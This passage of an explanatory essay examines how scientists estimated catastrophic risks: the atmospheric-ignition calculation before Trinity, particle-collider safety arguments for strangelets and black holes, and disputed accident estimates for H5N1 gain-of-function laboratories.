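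They also needed to know how often colliding nuclei react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which amounted to assuming that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. One version of the calculation used this value at all energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart, while another reduced it at low energies to allow for the repulsion.

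Other reactions might have added to the total. The particles from one reaction could strike other nitrogen nuclei, but experiments with neutrons and alpha particles had found peak cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn. Hydrogen could also react with nitrogen, and an explosion over the sea would throw up steam containing plenty of hydrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that neither source would add much to the nitrogen reactions.

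They then calculated the energy losses. The released energy goes mostly to the nuclei, spreading quickly among them and more slowly to the electrons. The electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes the hot region and no longer helps sustain the reaction.

At every temperature the three physicists considered, the losses were greater than the gains, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, the safety factor was only about 1.6. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes them as calling this a "disquieting feature".

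A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower. The safety factor is larger at lower temperatures, so the narrow margin of 1.6 did not apply to Trinity or to any bomb built since.

The hot region would also have to be large, because in a small one the fast particles would escape before they had shared their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere of air some tens of metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into heating it. Trinity's 20 kilotons came from the fission of little more than one kilogram. They noted that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy would go into radiation.

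An enormous bomb would heat a sphere of air so large that X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and, on average, take energy from them. This effect, a form of Compton scattering, would cool the air faster, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

### Their own reservation

Elsewhere in the report they were more cautious. In the abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, they wrote that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". On the last page they called it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, but they thought further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

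The lack of experiments was the less serious problem. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumed that nitrogen nuclei react on every contact, so a measurement was far more likely to widen the safety margin than to narrow it. The complexity was harder to guard against, because the paper modelled the burning as a simple advancing front and admitted a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. Choosing pessimistic values for a model's quantities gives no protection against a process that the model leaves out.

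They also pointed out that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide. Showing that the fire cannot spread without limit therefore does not rule out this smaller disaster, which needs a separate argument.

### Compton's "three in a million"

Most people who know this story have heard that the project went ahead despite a small, calculated chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance was less than about three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower.

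Later writers disagree on the figure. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller, and presents it only as the result of a calculation. In Buck's account it was first of all a threshold, the largest risk Compton would accept.

The physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that it was nonsense, that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability. He wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Ball also doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

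Nothing in LA-602 supports Buck's figure, and the method could not have produced it. The calculation compares the energy the reaction loses with the energy it produces. If the loss is larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out every time, rather than spreading in some fraction of explosions. The safety factor of 1.6, which is also not a probability, means that the conclusion would fail at 10 MeV if the true rate of energy production there were more than 1.6 times the assumed rate and the losses were as calculated.

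To get a probability, the physicists would have had to judge how likely their assumptions were to be wrong by that much, or how likely they were to have overlooked some other process. They could have tried, since a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense can apply even to an event that turns out to be impossible. But the number would have measured their confidence in their argument, and it would not have come from the energy balance. Bethe was right that the calculation gave no odds, but people could still have some doubt about the calculation.

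Bethe's public statements were less definite just after the war. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or the sea. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" in an article for the *Bulletin*. By the time he answered Dudley, physicists had measured the nitrogen reaction and tested much larger bombs, so he had better grounds for saying "impossible" than anyone had in 1945.

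If Compton did set a threshold, it would have been a decision rule, made by weighing the possible loss of everyone on Earth against the danger of a German bomb. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million corresponds to an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, not counting later generations. Physics can't determine whether that is acceptable. Applying the threshold would also have required an estimate of the probability of ignition, which the energy balance did not supply.

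The physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before releasing very powerful systems (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, The Guardian, 2025). He also urged them to publish the result as a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of such a system.

### Castle Bravo and the later checks

Castle Bravo, a nuclear test eight years after LA-602, gives some idea of how such calculations can go wrong and how much confidence they deserve. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

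The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and they treated lithium-7 as inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7, which produced much more tritium and therefore much more energy. The designers understood the physics but had left an important reaction out of their model. Ord and colleagues stress that this mistake occurred in a hard science, in an experiment that everyone knew was dangerous.

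Bravo's yield was between 1.9 and 3.75 times the prediction. An error that large in the rate of energy production would have overturned the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602, though not the much larger factors at temperatures that a bomb can reach. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to set an upper limit. If the designers had been equally pessimistic, they would have counted all the lithium-7 as fuel, and the explosion would have surprised them less.

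Bravo is therefore a reason to doubt that any single calculation can justify complete certainty, but only a weak reason to think this one was wrong. Ord and colleagues' main remedy for argument failure is to have other people check the result and to look for separate arguments for the same conclusion.

Over the next few decades, physicists did both. In 1952, seven years after Trinity, a new cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, began operating at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, partly to measure the reactions that Teller and his colleagues had had to guess at. Alexander Zucker, who ran the experiments, later said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the results mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Zucker and his colleagues found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, which widened the margin of safety.

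Nuclear tests also provided some evidence. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the air did not ignite. Underwater tests raised a separate worry that the oceans might ignite, because water is about a thousand times denser than air and full of hydrogen. Wiescher explains that the oceans were safe because hydrogen and oxygen nuclei react extremely rarely and release little energy when they do.

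In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, calculated what conditions a nuclear detonation would need to spread. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. An ocean could do so only if it contained twenty times as much deuterium as the real one, and even then it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 of the Soviet bombs, to set it off.

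## Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In the 1940s, the physicists who worried about igniting the air had no natural example to study. Half a century later, when people asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, physicists could reply that similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years.

A collider speeds up two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and crashes them into each other. The dispute concerned two machines, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which collides gold nuclei, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the alarm seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm a different fear. In 1999 Walter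 Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, raised the danger of black holes at Brookhaven in *Scientific American*. In his reply, Wilczek mentioned another possible disaster, involving "strangelets", which he called "not plausible". Reporters paid more attention to the possible disaster than to his judgment that it was implausible.

### Strange matter, vacuum decay and black holes

Atomic nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Matter that also contains strange quarks might be stable, and a small lump of it is called a strangelet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and sit in solid matter like any other nucleus. A negative one would attract nuclei and might absorb them. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it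 would sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might keep growing until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. Theorists did not expect negative strangelets to be stable, but they understood the forces between quarks too poorly to rule them out by theory alone.

Vacuum decay would be worse than the loss of the Earth alone. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. That region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

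Black holes became the main worry about the LHC. In standard gravitational theory, the LHC cannot make one because gravity between particles is far too weak. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect. Ord and colleagues recount that when two theorists proposed using colliders to test whether Hawking was right, critics began to ask why the safety of the Earth should depend on the answer.

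### The cosmic ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars since those bodies formed. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so already.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's own safety review, estimates how many collisions as energetic as the LHC's cosmic rays have already caused. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a collision between two LHC protons of 7 × 10¹² electronvolts each. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such cosmic rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and age gives more than 3 × 10²² hits. The LHC's two largest experiments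 each expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in total, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about a billion programmes there.

The comparison with cosmic rays is direct for vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand however fast the particles that made it were moving. Speed matters for strangelets and black holes, because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly shatter in its next collision with a nucleus, and a black hole without electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. In a collider the two beams have opposite momenta, so a new object could emerge slowly enough to remain on Earth. The survival of the Earth and Moon therefore does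 not rule out a strangelet that is dangerous only when slow.

### Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's limit

To close this gap, Dar and colleagues considered head-on collisions in nature. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other in space, and if such collisions could produce dangerous strangelets, a few would leave one moving slowly. It would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars and end up in a new star, which it would convert into strange matter in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers would then see more of these explosions than they do.

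Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. From the number of heavy cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues calculated that over 10 billion years a star would pick up a strangelet with a probability of about 10¹⁶ × p. With 25 billion stars in a typical galaxy, the yearly number of stars destroyed would be

(2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (10¹⁶ × p) / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p

A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed an extra 0.0025 a year, half the maximum normal rate. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives a probability of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion, per year of operation.

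The strength of this limit depends on how many relevant natural collisions have occurred. For the LHC, which was also going to collide lead nuclei, the same method gave a limit about 53,000 times weaker, or roughly one in 10,000 a year. The limit was weaker because cosmic rays of the higher energy are rarer and so provide less evidence; Dar and colleagues did not conclude that the LHC was 53,000 times as dangerous. They noted that if iron nuclei were as good at making strangelets as lead nuclei, the limits would be about a hundred billion times stronger, because iron is much more common in cosmic rays.

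### Kent's criticism

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected to what people had concluded from such limits, pointing out that an upper bound on a probability is not an estimate of it. The supernova record is consistent with any probability below the bound, including zero, which is the exact value if current theory is right. But someone who offers the bound *alone* as reassurance has to be willing to go ahead with the experiment even if the true probability is as high as the bound.

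The bound of two in a billion a year comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years. With six billion people then alive, the expected loss is up to 120 lives. Kent doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent also compared the bound with British rules for nuclear waste, which are meant to keep the yearly risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth would require a probability below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

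Dar and colleagues had also written, mistakenly, that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. A hazard rate of two in a billion a year gives a 63% chance of disaster over that time.

The panel that Brookhaven had appointed made a worse mistake. Its four physicists, including Wilczek, had derived their own limits on the risk from the survival of the Moon. The first version of their report described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed such remarks, declined to say what bound would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets harmless. Kent did not dispute those reasons, but he objected that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to obtain approval again.

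### Only survivors can look back

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Anyone who asks how often planets are destroyed must live on one that has survived, even if destruction is common. Vacuum decay might sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, with the Earth an extremely lucky exception, and people here would still see the same long, quiet past as people in a safe universe.

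One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets still pull on one another as expected, and very old stars are still shining, so strangelets and black holes cannot be destroying such bodies often. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because its bubble travels as fast as light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom relied instead on when the Earth formed, which was about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and later than many other habitable planets. If space were often sterilised, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that the average time between such disasters at any one place is more than 1.1 billion years, which means a risk of less than about one in a billion a year. The Brookhaven report had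 suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, so they divided this limit by 1,000 to get one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year for accelerators.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied to the first version of their paper. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting the next few billion years, so the Earth's late formation can't be used to estimate the rate. The argument works only for disasters, such as vacuum decay, that could ruin a region before its planets formed. In the revised paper, where Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes, vacuum decay is the only disaster for which they need the Earth's formation date. Kent's other objection, which still applies to the revised version, is that the factor was only 10, not 1,000,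 on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions. That would make the limit one in ten billion.

### Giddings and Mangano's layers

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses the risk from black holes at the LHC with several arguments instead of a probability. Each argument after the first assumes that the one before it has failed.

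A microscopic black hole made in a collider should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Several independent derivations lead to Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes evaporate. Even without it, quantum mechanics requires that an object made from ordinary particles be able to decay back into them unless a conservation law forbids it.

Even if black holes made at the LHC didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge because they would form from charged quarks. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. To be dangerous, a black hole would therefore have to lose its charge. The usual way of losing charge relies on the same quantum effects as evaporation, so evaporation would have to fail while charge loss still worked. Giddings and Mangano found it very hard to conceive of a consistent theory in which that happens.

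If a collider did produce a stable, neutral black hole, its growth rate would depend on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, growth inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes in white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes, and these would have destroyed the stars. Yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at every distance.

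Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### When the argument itself may be wrong

It is difficult to have that much confidence in any argument. Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is not. Adding the two cases gives

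P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the conditional probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. A safety report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and also thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

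P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Replacing the one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰, or with zero, would hardly change the total. Uncertainty about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but a reported probability this close to zero can fall only by a tiny amount.

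The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most of those errors were minor, such as rounding mistakes, and physicists may be more careful. But Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

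They divide argument failure into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate: Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it. The model, which applies a theory to a particular case, may leave something out, as it did at Castle Bravo. Or the calculation may be wrong: NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument is sound only if all three hold, so

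P(A) = P(theory) × P(model|theory) × P(calculation)

With invented figures of 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, P(A) is about 98.4%. Separating the kinds of failure is useful because each needs a different check. A colleague who repeats the arithmetic will catch an error in units but not a missing process. Kent found wrongly stated probabilities in the papers on RHIC. Those papers also neglected survivor bias, which Ord and colleagues class as a failure of the model, and the mistake went unnoticed during RHIC's first five years of operation.

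### How much the formula can tell us

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion people are alive, then P(X) must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assumed, generously in their view, that the LHC's safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and called for more analysis before CERN went ahead.

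Everything depends on that last probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. With their other figures unchanged, the expected deaths range widely:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65,000 |
| 0.15% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 650 |
| One in a million | 0.65 |

The 0.1% in the table is the value they chose for their first example, and it would put the LHC within the limit. There are also reasons to go much lower. A flaw in an argument for safety does not create a danger. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC, and after repairing it they still concluded that RHIC was safe. Even if Giddings and Mangano made a mistake somewhere, a black hole could destroy the Earth only if gravity were unusually strong at short distances, evaporation failed, and the black hole lost its charge. The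 formula is right, and it shows why nobody should take 10⁻⁴⁰ at face value. But it can't show that the LHC was too dangerous to run, because that depends on a number that comes from a judgment about physics.

Some critics replied that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and any tiny probability multiplied by billions of deaths looks alarming. Ord and colleagues answered that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. With a collider they don't obviously cancel, because physicists could describe how the harm might come about. This answer still means that someone has to judge a mechanism's plausibility before the formula is of any use. Kent also noted that RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a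 great many lives, and that the probability of this, though perhaps small, need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

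A second argument for the same conclusion helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If they share an assumption, and the second fails in one in ten of the cases where the first does, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000. Kent warned that the theoretical case against strangelets and the astronomical limits are linked in this way, since the limits also rely on theory. In Giddings and Mangano's case the link is reassuring, because if the quantum effects behind evaporation and loss of charge both fail to occur, the black holes stay charged, and the Earth's long survival of cosmic rays is evidence that they are harmless.

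### "Cannot be excluded" in court

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii to stop the LHC, but neither the court there nor the appeals court evaluated the physics. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported that the judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To sue at all, Wagner had to show a "credible threat of harm", and the judges held that he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". They added that the United States did not control CERN, so a ruling in his favour would have changed nothing.

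In Germany the judges said more about the standard of proof. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the LHC could destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted her government to press CERN to limit the LHC to the energies of older machines until experiments had disproved the danger. Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) agreed to consider her complaint before the main lawsuit had finished, because the LHC would probably reach the energy she feared before then, but it rejected the complaint.

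The Court held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. A scientific project's apocalyptic consequences must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. But the state does not have to disprove every warning by experiment. Anyone who wants it to act must explain coherently how the harm would come about, since officials could not otherwise tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". The Court observed that even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which is the loosest sense of "possible".

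The judges also ruled that a government may rely on well-tested scientific knowledge and need not provide any greater certainty. All citizens have to bear the risk that remains. In terms of the formula, a government may act on P(X|A) if it has consulted widely and assessed the risk responsibly. This rule works for courts, which can't settle disputes in physics, but it leaves scientists to check for argument failure. In this case the main reports came from CERN itself. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a later German ruling cited CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 as showing that a hazard was impossible.

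### What years of operation have added

The LHC has run, with interruptions, since 2010, but the Earth's survival is only weak evidence that the collider is safe. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, survival isn't evidence against a fast catastrophe, because nobody would be left to record one. Even if that reasoning is wrong, so few years without a catastrophe put only a loose upper limit on the annual risk. A slow catastrophe might not be visible yet. In one case that Giddings and Mangano examined, with two extra dimensions, a stable black hole would need at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

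Measurements from inside the detectors are more informative. Ellis and colleagues found that the particles RHIC had produced closely matched a simple model in which they condense out of a hot gas. In that model, strangelets form less readily as the collision energy rises, because fewer of the original protons and neutrons remain in the region where new particles form. If strangelets form in the same way as other particles, the LHC should make fewer of them than RHIC, if it makes any. This evidence is most useful for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, for which Dar and colleagues' supernova argument had given a weak limit of about one in 10,000 a year.

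## How likely is a pandemic from a flu laboratory?

Flu viruses are known to exist, unlike the objects that critics of the colliders feared, and they have caused a pandemic about every thirty years over the last century. Other viruses have infected laboratory workers in several countries. So when virologists produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals, the main dispute was about how likely a pandemic was, not whether a laboratory could start one. By early 2015, the two sides had published estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

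### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It rarely passes between people, but researchers worried that it might evolve to do so more easily. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams hoped to identify genetic changes that health officials could look for in wild viruses. Such work, which gives a pathogen a new ability, is called gain-of-function research.

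The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked both teams to delay publication while it considered whether someone could use the results to make a weapon. In January 2012 the researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both papers appeared in 2012.

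The experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets, but nobody could test whether the new viruses would spread between people. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals, while it assessed the risks and benefits.

### Three links in a chain

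Two supporters of the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered a calculation to show how such an assessment might work. They broke the risk into three links:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = P(infection) × P(pandemic | infection) × deaths in a pandemic

A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. The second term is the probability of a pandemic given that a worker has caught the virus. Splitting the risk this way allows each term to be assessed on its own evidence.

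For the first link, Lipsitch and Inglesby used reports from American laboratories that handle "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. Between 2004 and 2010, workers caught four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. These laboratories operated for a total of about 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

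For the second link, they cited a computer simulation in which an infected worker started an uncontrolled outbreak about 10% to 20% of the time. Simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the first two links gives the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year:

0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1% to 60% of those infected would die, and estimated a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a misprint for 20 million, since 1% of 24% of 7 billion people is about 17 million. Their expected loss of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year also fits a lower figure of 20 million.

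They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. For example, laboratories doing this work often have extra safeguards, but accident rates could be higher in countries with weaker standards. The calculation covered only accidents, not theft or deliberate release.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, put his own laboratory through the first two links. He began with the same accident reports but reached a very different result:

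| Per laboratory per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus | 1 in 500 | below 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 1 in 20 to 3 in 5 | below 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Both together | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen far less often than once every 33 billion years, and noted that the Earth is only 5 billion years old. His figure is for a worker infecting someone else, which might not lead to a pandemic. But he started from the same 5% to 60% chance of uncontrolled spread, so the two estimates are close enough to compare.

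The gap comes from eight changes:

| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses (none reported, treated as fewer than one) | 4 |
| Ten people with access to the laboratory, not the average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinating staff against H5N1 | 2.9 |
| Giving the antiviral drug oseltamivir after any exposure | 5 |
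| Less virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| A virus that spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |
| All together | about 40 million |

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's result would be once in 330,000 years instead of once in 33 billion.

He had some basis for each. The quarantine factor, for example, came from research suggesting that adults normally meet about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would expose at most a partner. For the factor of 10, he said the true size of the effect was unknown and he was assuming it was at least that large.

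### Which accident record to use

Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the accident record of high-containment laboratories in general. Fouchier argued that every laboratory is different and that the average is a poor guide to one where staff handle the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight boxes. Both starting points are reasonable. The general record contains more accidents to count, while an estimate for one laboratory can account for its safeguards but relies more on judgment.

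*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, objected to how Fouchier handled the absence of viral infections. If the true rate is r per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in N laboratory-years is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is 3. The usual upper limit is therefore 3/N, whereas Fouchier used 1/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years, 3/N is 0.15%, not much below the original 0.2%. The real limit should be higher, because many of those laboratory-years belonged to laboratories that worked with bacteria or at other safety levels. But replacing 1 with 3 in Fouchier's calculation only triples his result, so this mistake explains little of the gap.

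Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. He later said that just over a handful of laboratories were studying airborne spread of bird flu. If six laboratories had each worked for ten years, an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year would still leave an 89% chance of no infections, so either side would have predicted the clean record.

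The general records are not very solid either. Lipsitch and Inglesby had a second source, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose level 3 laboratories recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 106 years of full-time work. The select agent reports give four infections in 70,000 person-years, or one per 17,500. The two rates differ by a factor of about 165 before any adjustment for special safeguards. This may be partly because the 70,000 includes everyone allowed to enter, however little time they spent inside. Lipsitch and Inglesby also warned that laboratories often fail to report infections, and cited a review that singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for inadequate reporting.

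### Safeguards that fail together

The effects of several safeguards can be multiplied together only if each safeguard remains as effective when the others have failed. Three of Fouchier's factors do not meet this condition, because antiviral treatment, the reduction in shedding that depends on it, and quarantine all require someone to notice the exposure.

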